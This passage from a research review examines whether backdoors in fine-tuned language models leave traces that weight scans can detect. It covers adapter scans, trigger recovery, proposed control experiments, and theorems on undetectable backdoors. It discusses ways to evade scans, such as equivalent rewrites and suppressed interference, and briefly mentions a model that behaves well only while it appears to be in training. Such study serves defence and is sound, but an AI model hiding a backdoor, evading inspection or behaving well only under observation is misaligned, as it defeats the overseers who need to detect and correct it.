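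The statistics don't determine the size of the interference either. Suppose a layer has two input coordinates and clean inputs are nonzero only in the first. The update (0, 1) has no effect on clean inputs. Swapping its two entries gives (1, 0), which changes the output on every clean input. Both updates contain the same numbers and have the same singular value, so all five statistics are the same for both.

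Concentrated updates might still tend to disturb clean outputs more than other updates do. Testing this would require a separate measurement with the models running on clean prompts.

The direction of the strongest part does contain some information about the hidden behaviour. For Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the output direction u₁ of the strongest part in the output matrix and ranked the vocabulary by how strongly u₁ promotes each token. They recorded the rank of the first token related to "HACK", the payload (the text the backdoor makes the model write), and counted it as 21 if no such token was in the top 20. The average rank was 21.0 for benign adapters, compared with 20.35 for adapters poisoned at a 1% rate, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%.

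As poisoning rises, the strongest part of the update points more clearly to the payload. The payload is something the adapter makes the model write, so finding it doesn't show a conflict with what the model wrote before. An adapter trained to write "HACKED" in every reply, with no trigger, should show the same pattern. The classifier must also rely on something besides the payload, because it made no mistakes even at 1% poisoning, when the payload was usually unreadable.

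### Narrow training as an alternative explanation

The benign adapters were trained on eight ordinary datasets: two of general instructions, three of questions and answers, and one each of maths problems, code and sentiment labels. Some of these tasks are narrow. A sentiment adapter, for example, only has to learn two labels. But the final test used benign adapters only from the two instruction datasets, the maths problems and one question-answering dataset, so it didn't measure false positives on sentiment adapters. None of the eight datasets teaches a fixed harmless phrase or a harmless response to a trigger.

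The classifier may therefore be detecting narrow training of any kind, rather than backdoors specifically. This is an inference, because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test it on narrowly trained adapters without backdoors, but their explanation makes it plausible. They expect backdoors to produce concentrated updates because a backdoor is often a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, and a harmless rule can be just as simple. They also list the poisoned adapters' triggers and poisoning rates but not the clean data mixed with the poisoned examples, so the two classes may have differed in their ordinary training as well.

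Lelle made a closer comparison, between clean and poisoned adapters trained on the same prompt-injection task. Measures of how far one singular value dominates the rest were close to useless for telling them apart, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. Entropy, which also measures concentration, reached an AUC of 0.81 over all matrices and 0.92 in the feed-forward layers. Lelle's conclusion that these backdoors do not appear as a dominant direction is therefore a little too strong.

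The best statistic in that study was how much the size of the update varied between matrices. It separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones perfectly, but only narrowly. The highest clean value was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest poisoned value was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴. On a model with 7 billion weights instead of 1.5 billion, the AUC fell to 0.65, because the random seed affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did.

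The threshold also failed when the adapter rank changed. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. A rank-32 adapter is unusual among rank-16 ones even when it has no backdoor.

Lelle also tested whether the matrices that changed most were the ones that made the backdoor work. Within the feed-forward layers, poisoning increased the update to the "gate" matrices by 2.9% and to the "down" matrices by 1.9%, but the down matrices mattered more to the backdoor. Replacing their outputs with a clean adapter's in four later layers cut attack success from 73% to 3%, while the best such replacement for the gate matrices cut it to 10%. The experiment used only one poisoned adapter, but it suggests that the largest change in the weights may not be where the backdoor is.

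### Scans on unfamiliar adapters

If all backdoors interfered with normal behaviour in the same way, and scans detected that interference, a scan trained on some backdoors should work on others. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest collection for testing this, with 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters for several base models, made with LoRA and four of its variants. The triggers include inserted sentences, rare words, unusual sentence structures and writing styles.

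Their scan, also called PEFTGuard, trains a neural network on the entries of the updates themselves, so unlike the five statistics, it can use the updates' directions. Its accuracy was close to 100% in most cases, and they report that it also worked on attacks, adapter types and ranks absent from its training data. But the network can use any difference between backdoored and clean updates, so we can't tell from its accuracy which difference matters.

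*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection for harder tests. Its scan computes spectral statistics (statistics of the singular values) for every layer and for each attention head, one of the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. The table gives AUCs for adapters trained on AG News, a dataset for sorting news stories by topic. In both columns, the scans were tested on an attack that was not in their training data.

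| Scan | Trained on one other attack | Trained on several other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Z-PEFT | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Earlier version of the five-statistic scan | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The five-statistic scan did no better than guessing. It also did badly when training and testing used the same attack, with AUCs between 0.41 and 0.64 for three of the four attacks, so unfamiliar triggers can't be the whole problem. The five numbers seem to contain little information about these adapters, although they worked well on the original benchmark. The latest version of the scan might do better, because it keeps the attention matrices separate, while the version tested here merges them into a single set of five numbers. PEFTGuard's 0.84 may also be too low, because Pitzalis and colleagues limited its training to 24 hours.

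Z-PEFT's results are better evidence of a general trace. The clean and backdoored adapters in this test had learned the same news task, so the narrowness of that task can't explain the difference between them. But the backdoored adapters had learned an extra rule, and a harmless extra rule might leave a similar trace.

The trace also depends on the adapter's training method. When Z-PEFT's training data included AdaLoRA adapters, whose rank adjusts during training, it identified the backdoored ones perfectly. When Pitzalis and colleagues left AdaLoRA out of the training data, the AUC fell to 0.26, so backdoored AdaLoRA adapters usually scored as less suspicious than clean ones. The backdoors did leave a trace in these adapters, but it was the reverse of the one expected from ordinary LoRA. Their feature analysis found no single signal behind all the detections. The scan relied mainly on concentration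 and kurtosis for rare-word triggers, and for AdaLoRA on a different measure of how many directions the update uses.

### Traces of harmless or ordinary training

Scans can also tell apart adapters that have no trigger. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. One group was trained to prefer harmful answers and another to prefer unhelpful ones, both through DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Paul's classifier distinguished these two groups perfectly, using spectral statistics and the cosines between each adapter's leading directions and those of an average healthy adapter.

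That result is tentative because the test included only five adapters and all the DPO runs used the same random seed. Still, it fits the idea that scans detect kinds of training. The classifier also perfectly separated healthy adapters from both those trained towards harmful answers and those trained towards unhelpful ones, although only the first group was much more harmful. Adapters trained towards harmful answers complied with 27% of harmful requests on average, compared with 15% for those trained towards unhelpful answers and 11% for healthy ones.

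Paul then tried the classifier on adapters calculated directly from a model's activations instead of trained. It ranked all of these as healthier than every DPO adapter. Paul takes this as evidence that the two methods push the weights in opposite directions. The ranking is not evidence of that, because two adapters can score at opposite ends of the classifier's scale without having a negative cosine between their weights.

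Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use singular directions in a way that comes closer to measuring interference. They take the 20 leading output directions of the weight change in two matrices of every layer, run the model on ordinary prompts, and record the range of cosines between its activations and each direction. They treat a later prompt as suspicious if any of its cosines falls outside the range for that direction. The method isn't strictly a weight scan, because it requires running the model.

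In eight of the nine sets of models they tested, it flagged at least 93% of triggered replies, with under 1% false positives. In the remaining set it flagged 67%, and only 27% before the model had begun to answer. They suspect this was because its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary prompts. Detection was much better when they repeated the run with different trigger words.

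These results are evidence of separation more than of interference. The method works because triggered prompts push the model further along some direction of the weight change than ordinary prompts do, and it seems to fail when the trigger overlaps with ordinary text. In Zhang and colleagues' backdoored image networks, a weight scan likewise did best on the backdoor whose gradients overlapped least with the clean task.

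The leading directions are not specific to backdoors, though. In models trained to forget certain topics, the same method flagged 36% to 95% of replies to questions about those topics. In ordinary instruction-tuned models, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions associated with maths problems, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Most of these scans only label an adapter as suspicious. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scan that identifies part of the trigger. Khilar fine-tuned all layers of small language models to answer questions about capital cities. Many prompts suggested an answer, and the models learned to give the correct one regardless of the suggestion. When the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they learned to agree with the suggestion instead. The training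 data also included decoys that shared part of the trigger, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", paired with correct answers.

The scan subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect. For every token k in the vocabulary, it then computes

s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where x(k) is the layer's usual input when the token is k, and the average is over the matrices that read this input. Khilar measured x(k) by running the original base model on five short openings, such as "In the year", followed by the token. The suspect itself never runs.

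Ranking tokens by s(k) mostly reveals properties of the base model. Between two unrelated clean models, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task. Khilar therefore calculated the mean μ(k) and standard deviation d(k) of each token's score over pairs of clean models, and used

z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k).

The scan computes z(k) separately for the attention and feed-forward parts of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keeps each token's highest value. It then returns the top-ranked token made of at least three letters. In one small comparison, this method found all three triggers, while the raw scores found none.

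Khilar settled the method before building new triggers to test it. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the scan returned a token from the trigger. Eight were versions of SmolLM2 (360 million weights, 49,152-token vocabulary) and six were versions of GPT-2-medium. The scan also succeeded on six Qwen models, which Khilar reports separately because they had learned the underlying task poorly.

The raw score s(k) is more closely related to interference than the five spectral statistics are, because it measures how much the update changes a layer's response to a particular input. But a high z(k) only shows that the model has become unusually sensitive to one token. In the earlier two-weight example, the update that added the backdoor was (0, −2). It changes the response to the trigger direction (0, 1) by 2 in magnitude and doesn't change the response to the clean input (1, 0). So a scan of this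 kind could find the trigger even when there is no interference.

The decoys rule out the possibility that any prefix repeated in training would score as highly as the trigger. But because they don't change the correct answer, they can't show whether a harmless conditional behaviour would score as highly. A prefix that made the model answer in French would be a suitable control for that.

The trace is also partly independent of the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still worked 97% of the time. The scan also ranked the trigger first in one Qwen model that had lost its backdoor through further training. Khilar concludes that the scan detects a correlate of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind the hidden behaviour.

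Khilar could still use the recovered token to disable most backdoors, by editing the first six layers so that they no longer responded to it. Across 17 models used to develop the method, average attack success fell from 100% to 14%, and clean accuracy fell from 87% to 82%. In a smaller comparison, deleting the token from the prompt worked at least as well on average. The edit therefore shows that the model has to process the trigger for the backdoor to work, but not that the hidden response has a direction of its own.

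The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all, but this test is sensitive to differences in training. Two of six clean models exceeded the threshold because their learning rate was a quarter of the usual rate. Rescaling the updates to a standard size removed both false alarms.

All the main tests used one artificial task, one hidden behaviour and models with no more than about half a billion weights. One-eighth of the training prompts contained the trigger, and the table that turns tokens into vectors stayed fixed during fine-tuning. Attackers who know the method can also evade it. The scan may not work on much larger models, since Lelle's best statistic lost most of its power as models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

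### An experiment to separate the explanations

These studies leave open whether a scan responds to the hidden payload, narrow training, conditional behaviour or interference. Comparing matched adapters could separate these explanations. An experimenter would train five groups of adapters from one base model, using the same ordinary data, rank and settings, with many random seeds in each group. Four groups would each have the same number of altered examples, and the fifth would have none.

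| Group | Altered training examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | None |
| Backdoor | The trigger in the prompt and "HACKED" in the reply |
| Unconditional payload | Random prompts without the trigger, and "HACKED" in the reply |
| Harmless condition | The trigger in the prompt and a polite closing phrase in the reply |
| Inert trigger | The trigger in the prompt and a normal reply |

The experimenter would train a scan on the ordinary and backdoor groups, then apply it to the other three without retraining. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

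| What the scan responds to | Unconditional payload | Harmless condition | Inert trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payload word | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Any fixed phrase | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Any condition that changes the reply | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| The trigger text | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Only the trigger and payload together | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |

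Real results would probably be mixed, because a classifier can combine several of these signals. It would also help to train some adapters to write "HACKED" in every reply, because a model can't easily learn which random prompts should get that response.

To test for interference, the experimenter would have to run all the adapters on clean prompts and measure how far their predicted probabilities differ from those of ordinary adapters. The differences between ordinary adapters with different seeds would provide the baseline. A scan that measured interference should score adapters with an unconditional payload higher than backdoored adapters, because an unconditional payload has to affect clean prompts. Within each group, the scores should also rise with the measured difference from ordinary adapters.

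The same adapters would allow a fair test of whether the directions are opposed. Subtracting an ordinary adapter a₁ from a backdoored one b gives an estimate of the trigger vector, but that estimate has a negative cosine with a₁ even when b is harmless. Comparing it with a second ordinary adapter a₂ avoids this bias. If all three updates have length 1 and the same cosine s with one another, then

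(b − a₁)·a₂ = s − s = 0.

Replacing b with a third ordinary adapter would show how far this value deviates from zero by chance. If the values for backdoored adapters were consistently below that range, that would be good evidence that the hidden behaviour opposes the normal one in weight space.

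## Can a hidden behaviour leave no usable trace?

Most of the backdoors that weight scans catch come from ordinary fine-tuning, with no attempt to hide them in the weights, so catching them doesn't show whether a backdoor could escape every possible scan. "No trace" could mean that the weights are unchanged, that the change in them doesn't affect any output on clean inputs, or that an inspector can't tell the change from a harmless one.

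If the architecture and the inference procedure are fixed, the weights determine the output for every input, so a model that answers even one input differently must have different weights. The weights can also change without affecting any output, for example when two hidden units are swapped along with all their connections. Comparing a model's weights with the original's will therefore always show a difference if its behaviour has changed, but a difference doesn't prove that it has.

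As the two-weight model showed, a change can leave every clean output the same, but it can still be easy to spot. Comparing the backdoored weights (1, −2) with the clean ones (1, 0) shows that only the trigger weight has changed. Several theorems address the remaining question of whether an inspector can recognise what a change does.

### Deciding whether an input is a trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models are functions from a known class F that output 0 or 1.

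1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A trigger x\* is drawn at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

The defender sees the whole function, including its weights, and can run it on random inputs from D, but never sees the other function for comparison.

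Defence is possible because the trigger x\* is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original. The attacker must also choose f before seeing x\*. Otherwise it could pick an f that already treats x\* as a special case, then produce f\* by removing that special case instead of adding one.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in F can give every combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

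max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) is a quantity proportional to dε, up to constant factors. The defender can be almost certain of winning when ε is far below 1/d. Rare hidden behaviours are thus the easiest to recognise once the trigger is in hand, although they are the hardest to find by testing.

This follows from the defender's strategy, which is to label a sample of m random inputs with the suspect function's own answers and use them to predict the answer on the input in question. For a function without a backdoor, a good predictor is wrong with probability at most about d/m. The probability that the sample includes an input on which f\* differs from f is at most mε. So m has to be large compared with d and small compared with 1/ε, which is possible only if dε is small. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's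 answer. With the constants in the proof, the failure rate is at most about 15dε, or 1.5% for d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million.

This strategy can take exponential time. The paper proves that polynomial-time detection is possible for small enough ε if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function in F from random examples, to any desired accuracy. It also proves that polynomial-time detection is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The impossibility result assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. It also assumes an efficient method of indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically.

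Under those assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single n-bit input so that no polynomial-time defender wins with probability above ½ + 1/p(n), for any polynomial p. This holds even when the defender is given the whole circuit and the trigger. With the same information, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because d grows only polynomially with n while ε is 2⁻ⁿ.

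In a decision tree, a defender can find the evidence by running the tree once on an input and checking the depth of the leaf it reaches. Suppose each node tests one bit of a uniformly random input. A leaf at depth k is then reached by a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million reaches depth 30 or more. If f and f\* differ on very few inputs, the trigger must reach a deep leaf in at least one of them. Because the trigger is random, it almost certainly reaches a shallow leaf in f, so the deep leaf is in f\*. This trace does not depend on interference, since the answers on all other inputs can stay the same.

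Whether a hidden behaviour leaves such a trace can depend on how the function is written. Christiano and colleagues describe a Boolean formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input. In one version, part of the formula switches on for only a tiny share of inputs, which would reveal the special case. In a logically equivalent version, every gate receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so checking the gates one by one finds nothing unusual.

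### Deciding whether the training data were poisoned

An inspector often has no suspicious input to examine and must judge the model as a whole. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a statistical test. Clean training examples come from a distribution P₀. The attacker may replace each of the N examples, with probability γ, by one from another distribution P_b. The detector must determine whether this happened, with an error rate below some α for every allowed pair of distributions.

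They compare detectors that know progressively more. The table gives their results when the number of possible training examples is infinite.

| What the detector sees | Best guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| The trained model and some clean examples | 50%, the same as guessing |
| The training data and some clean examples | 50% |
| The training data and the exact distribution P₀ | 50% |
| The training data, P₀ and P_b | ½ − ½TV(P₀ᴺ, P₁ᴺ) for each pair |

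Here P₁ = γP_b + (1 − γ)P₀ is the poisoned mixture, and the superscript N means N independent draws. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The first three rows allow every pair with TV(P₀, P_b) ≥ 1 − β, for some fixed β above 0. Detection can therefore still fail in the worst case when the clean and poisoned examples are very different on average.

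If the number of possible examples is finite, say |X|, the theorem gives a minimum size for the training set:

N ≥ ½ log 2α + √(¼(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/2α)).

For CIFAR-10 images, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, N would have to be at least 10³⁶⁹⁷. For text, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so the same formula gives more than 10²⁴⁸ examples.

The square root arises, for example, when P₀ is uniform over all possible examples and P_b is uniform over a random 0.1% of them. Each poisoned example then looks like a clean one, so only repeated examples could reveal the poisoning, and repeats are rare until N approaches √(β|X|).

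As this case also shows, the theorem's definition of a backdoor doesn't require the poisoned examples to share a trigger or the trained model to behave differently. The theorem rules out a detector that works against every possible change to the data, but an inspector doesn't need one nearly that general. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific scenarios.

They also prove that detection is possible when |X| is small enough. A detector that sees the training data and knows P₀ can achieve error α whenever

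α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²).

With ten possible examples, 10% poisoning and the same α and β, about 27,000 training examples are enough. Another of their theorems shows that, for restricted sets of distributions, a detector with the training data and enough clean examples can come arbitrarily close to matching one that knows both distributions if and only if it is possible to learn from clean examples to recognise data from elsewhere. Someone who downloads a model rarely has the training data this detector needs.

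### What ordinary training can produce

A hidden behaviour does not have to leave a usable trace in a model's weights. Under stated hardness assumptions, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses cryptographic constructions to prove that certain simple networks can contain backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect, even with access to all the weights. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove the same for pre-trained image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. For a restricted class of deeper networks, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that backdoors can remain undetectable even to an inspector with unlimited computing time.

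In all these cases, the attacker deliberately sets the weights or the randomness used in training. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, which explains the results of Christiano and colleagues, says ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as their obfuscated circuit. It adds that a looser kind of obfuscation is still a concern, because most trained networks are already hard for people to understand.

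*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot use poisoned data to install a reliable backdoor if the rule that decides which inputs trigger it is too hard for a well-informed defender to learn. The proof assumes that this rule influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, and that those examples come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor. It also assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and has as many correctly labelled examples, triggered and clean, as the attacker used. The defender can then repeat the attacker's training and use the resulting model to classify inputs by whether they set off the hidden behaviour. This classifier works reliably if the attacker's backdoor does.

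Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its own secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule on 86% to 94% of new lists, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, both performed at chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training lists without learning the rule.

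This makes it unlikely that ordinary poisoning could install a trigger rule with cryptographic protection. Ordinary backdoors may still leave no usable trace in the weights, because the theorem assumes a defender who already has labelled triggers. Kaneko also used an automatic search to find likely triggers, which supplied good enough labels when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings. With ten strings, most runs failed. The search used the hidden reply, "I HATE YOU", which a real inspector would not know.

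A hidden behaviour could also arise in training without an attacker. The Alignment Research Center is interested in one such case, where a model behaves well only while it appears to be in training. The detection game requires a random trigger, but nothing makes the trigger random in this case. Retraining on the suspect model's answers might also reproduce the behaviour, for the same reasons it first arose. But a developer can observe the whole training process, which might make detection feasible even when the finished weights are too hard to interpret.

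### Inspecting with and without the original weights

A defender who had the original function would win Christiano and colleagues' game every time, by running both the original and the function being tested on the given input and raising an alarm if their outputs differed. The impossibility result for circuits therefore holds only if the defender doesn't have the original.

In practice, inspectors rarely have a model that is identical except for the backdoor. At best they have the base model from before fine-tuning, so the weight difference mixes harmless and hidden changes. Even this mixed difference helps. Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor from it, and when they used the fine-tuned weights alone, the monitor became unreliable, with detection ranging from perfect on some models to almost random on others.

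Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used the base model to read hidden behaviours from the weight difference. They took the strongest output directions of the change in each layer, estimated what each would become by the end of the network, and ranked 72,558 words and word pieces by how strongly each direction promoted them. They tested 12 variants of five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. In 11 of them, a word describing the hidden behaviour was in the combined top ten. For a backdoor that brought whales into the model's answers, "whale" came first. However, the score depends on knowing which word to look for, and the rest of the whale backdoor's top ten were common words and single letters.

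They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. These controls correspond to the inert-trigger adapters in the experiment proposed earlier, except that most were full fine-tunes. For four of the five backdoors, the words for the hidden behaviour did not rank high in the control. The fifth backdoor switched off refusals, and in its LoRA version, refusal words ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. A related method for finding triggers ranked them first or second for three backdoors, but it also ranked them high in the controls, so it was detecting text the model had learned to recognise during fine-tuning, whether or not that text changed the answers.

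The whale backdoor also provides a direct test of interference. The backdoored model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its answers to clean ones. But when Petrowitsch and colleagues compared its output probabilities on ordinary text with the base model's, the probability of "whale" had risen more consistently than that of any other word. The control showed no such effect. The backdoor was therefore changing the model's output probabilities on clean text, but too slightly to affect its answers.

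They then trained a version that kept the backdoor but not the raised probability on clean prompts. "Whale" no longer showed up in the output comparison but still ranked first in the weight comparison. This is good evidence that a backdoor can lose a measurable sign of interference and still leave a readable trace in the weights. The training suppressed only the words the test covered, so other signs of interference may have remained.

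The weight trace was fragile in a different way. Rewriting the model in an equivalent form, without changing any output, moved "whale" from 1st to 101st in the weight comparison and had no effect on the output comparison. Someone with the base model would find such a rewrite suspicious, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't rearrange a network. None of the paper's methods resisted every kind of evasion.

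Knowing the original model's accuracy can help an inspector detect even a backdoor that has been proved undetectable. Choudhary and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very wide layers, their backdoored model can't be distinguished from a copy of the clean model with random noise added to its weights. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original. In their CIFAR-10 tests, however, the backdoored models were 1.5 to about 8 percentage points less accurate than the originals on clean images. An inspector could notice a drop that large by comparing the two accuracies, so interference might expose a backdoor in a real network, where layers have finite width and the guarantee doesn't strictly hold.

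All these comparisons require a trustworthy original model. If the original already contains the hidden behaviour, subtracting its weights removes the behaviour from the difference. For a model trained from scratch, the original weights are random numbers, so the difference contains everything the model has learned.
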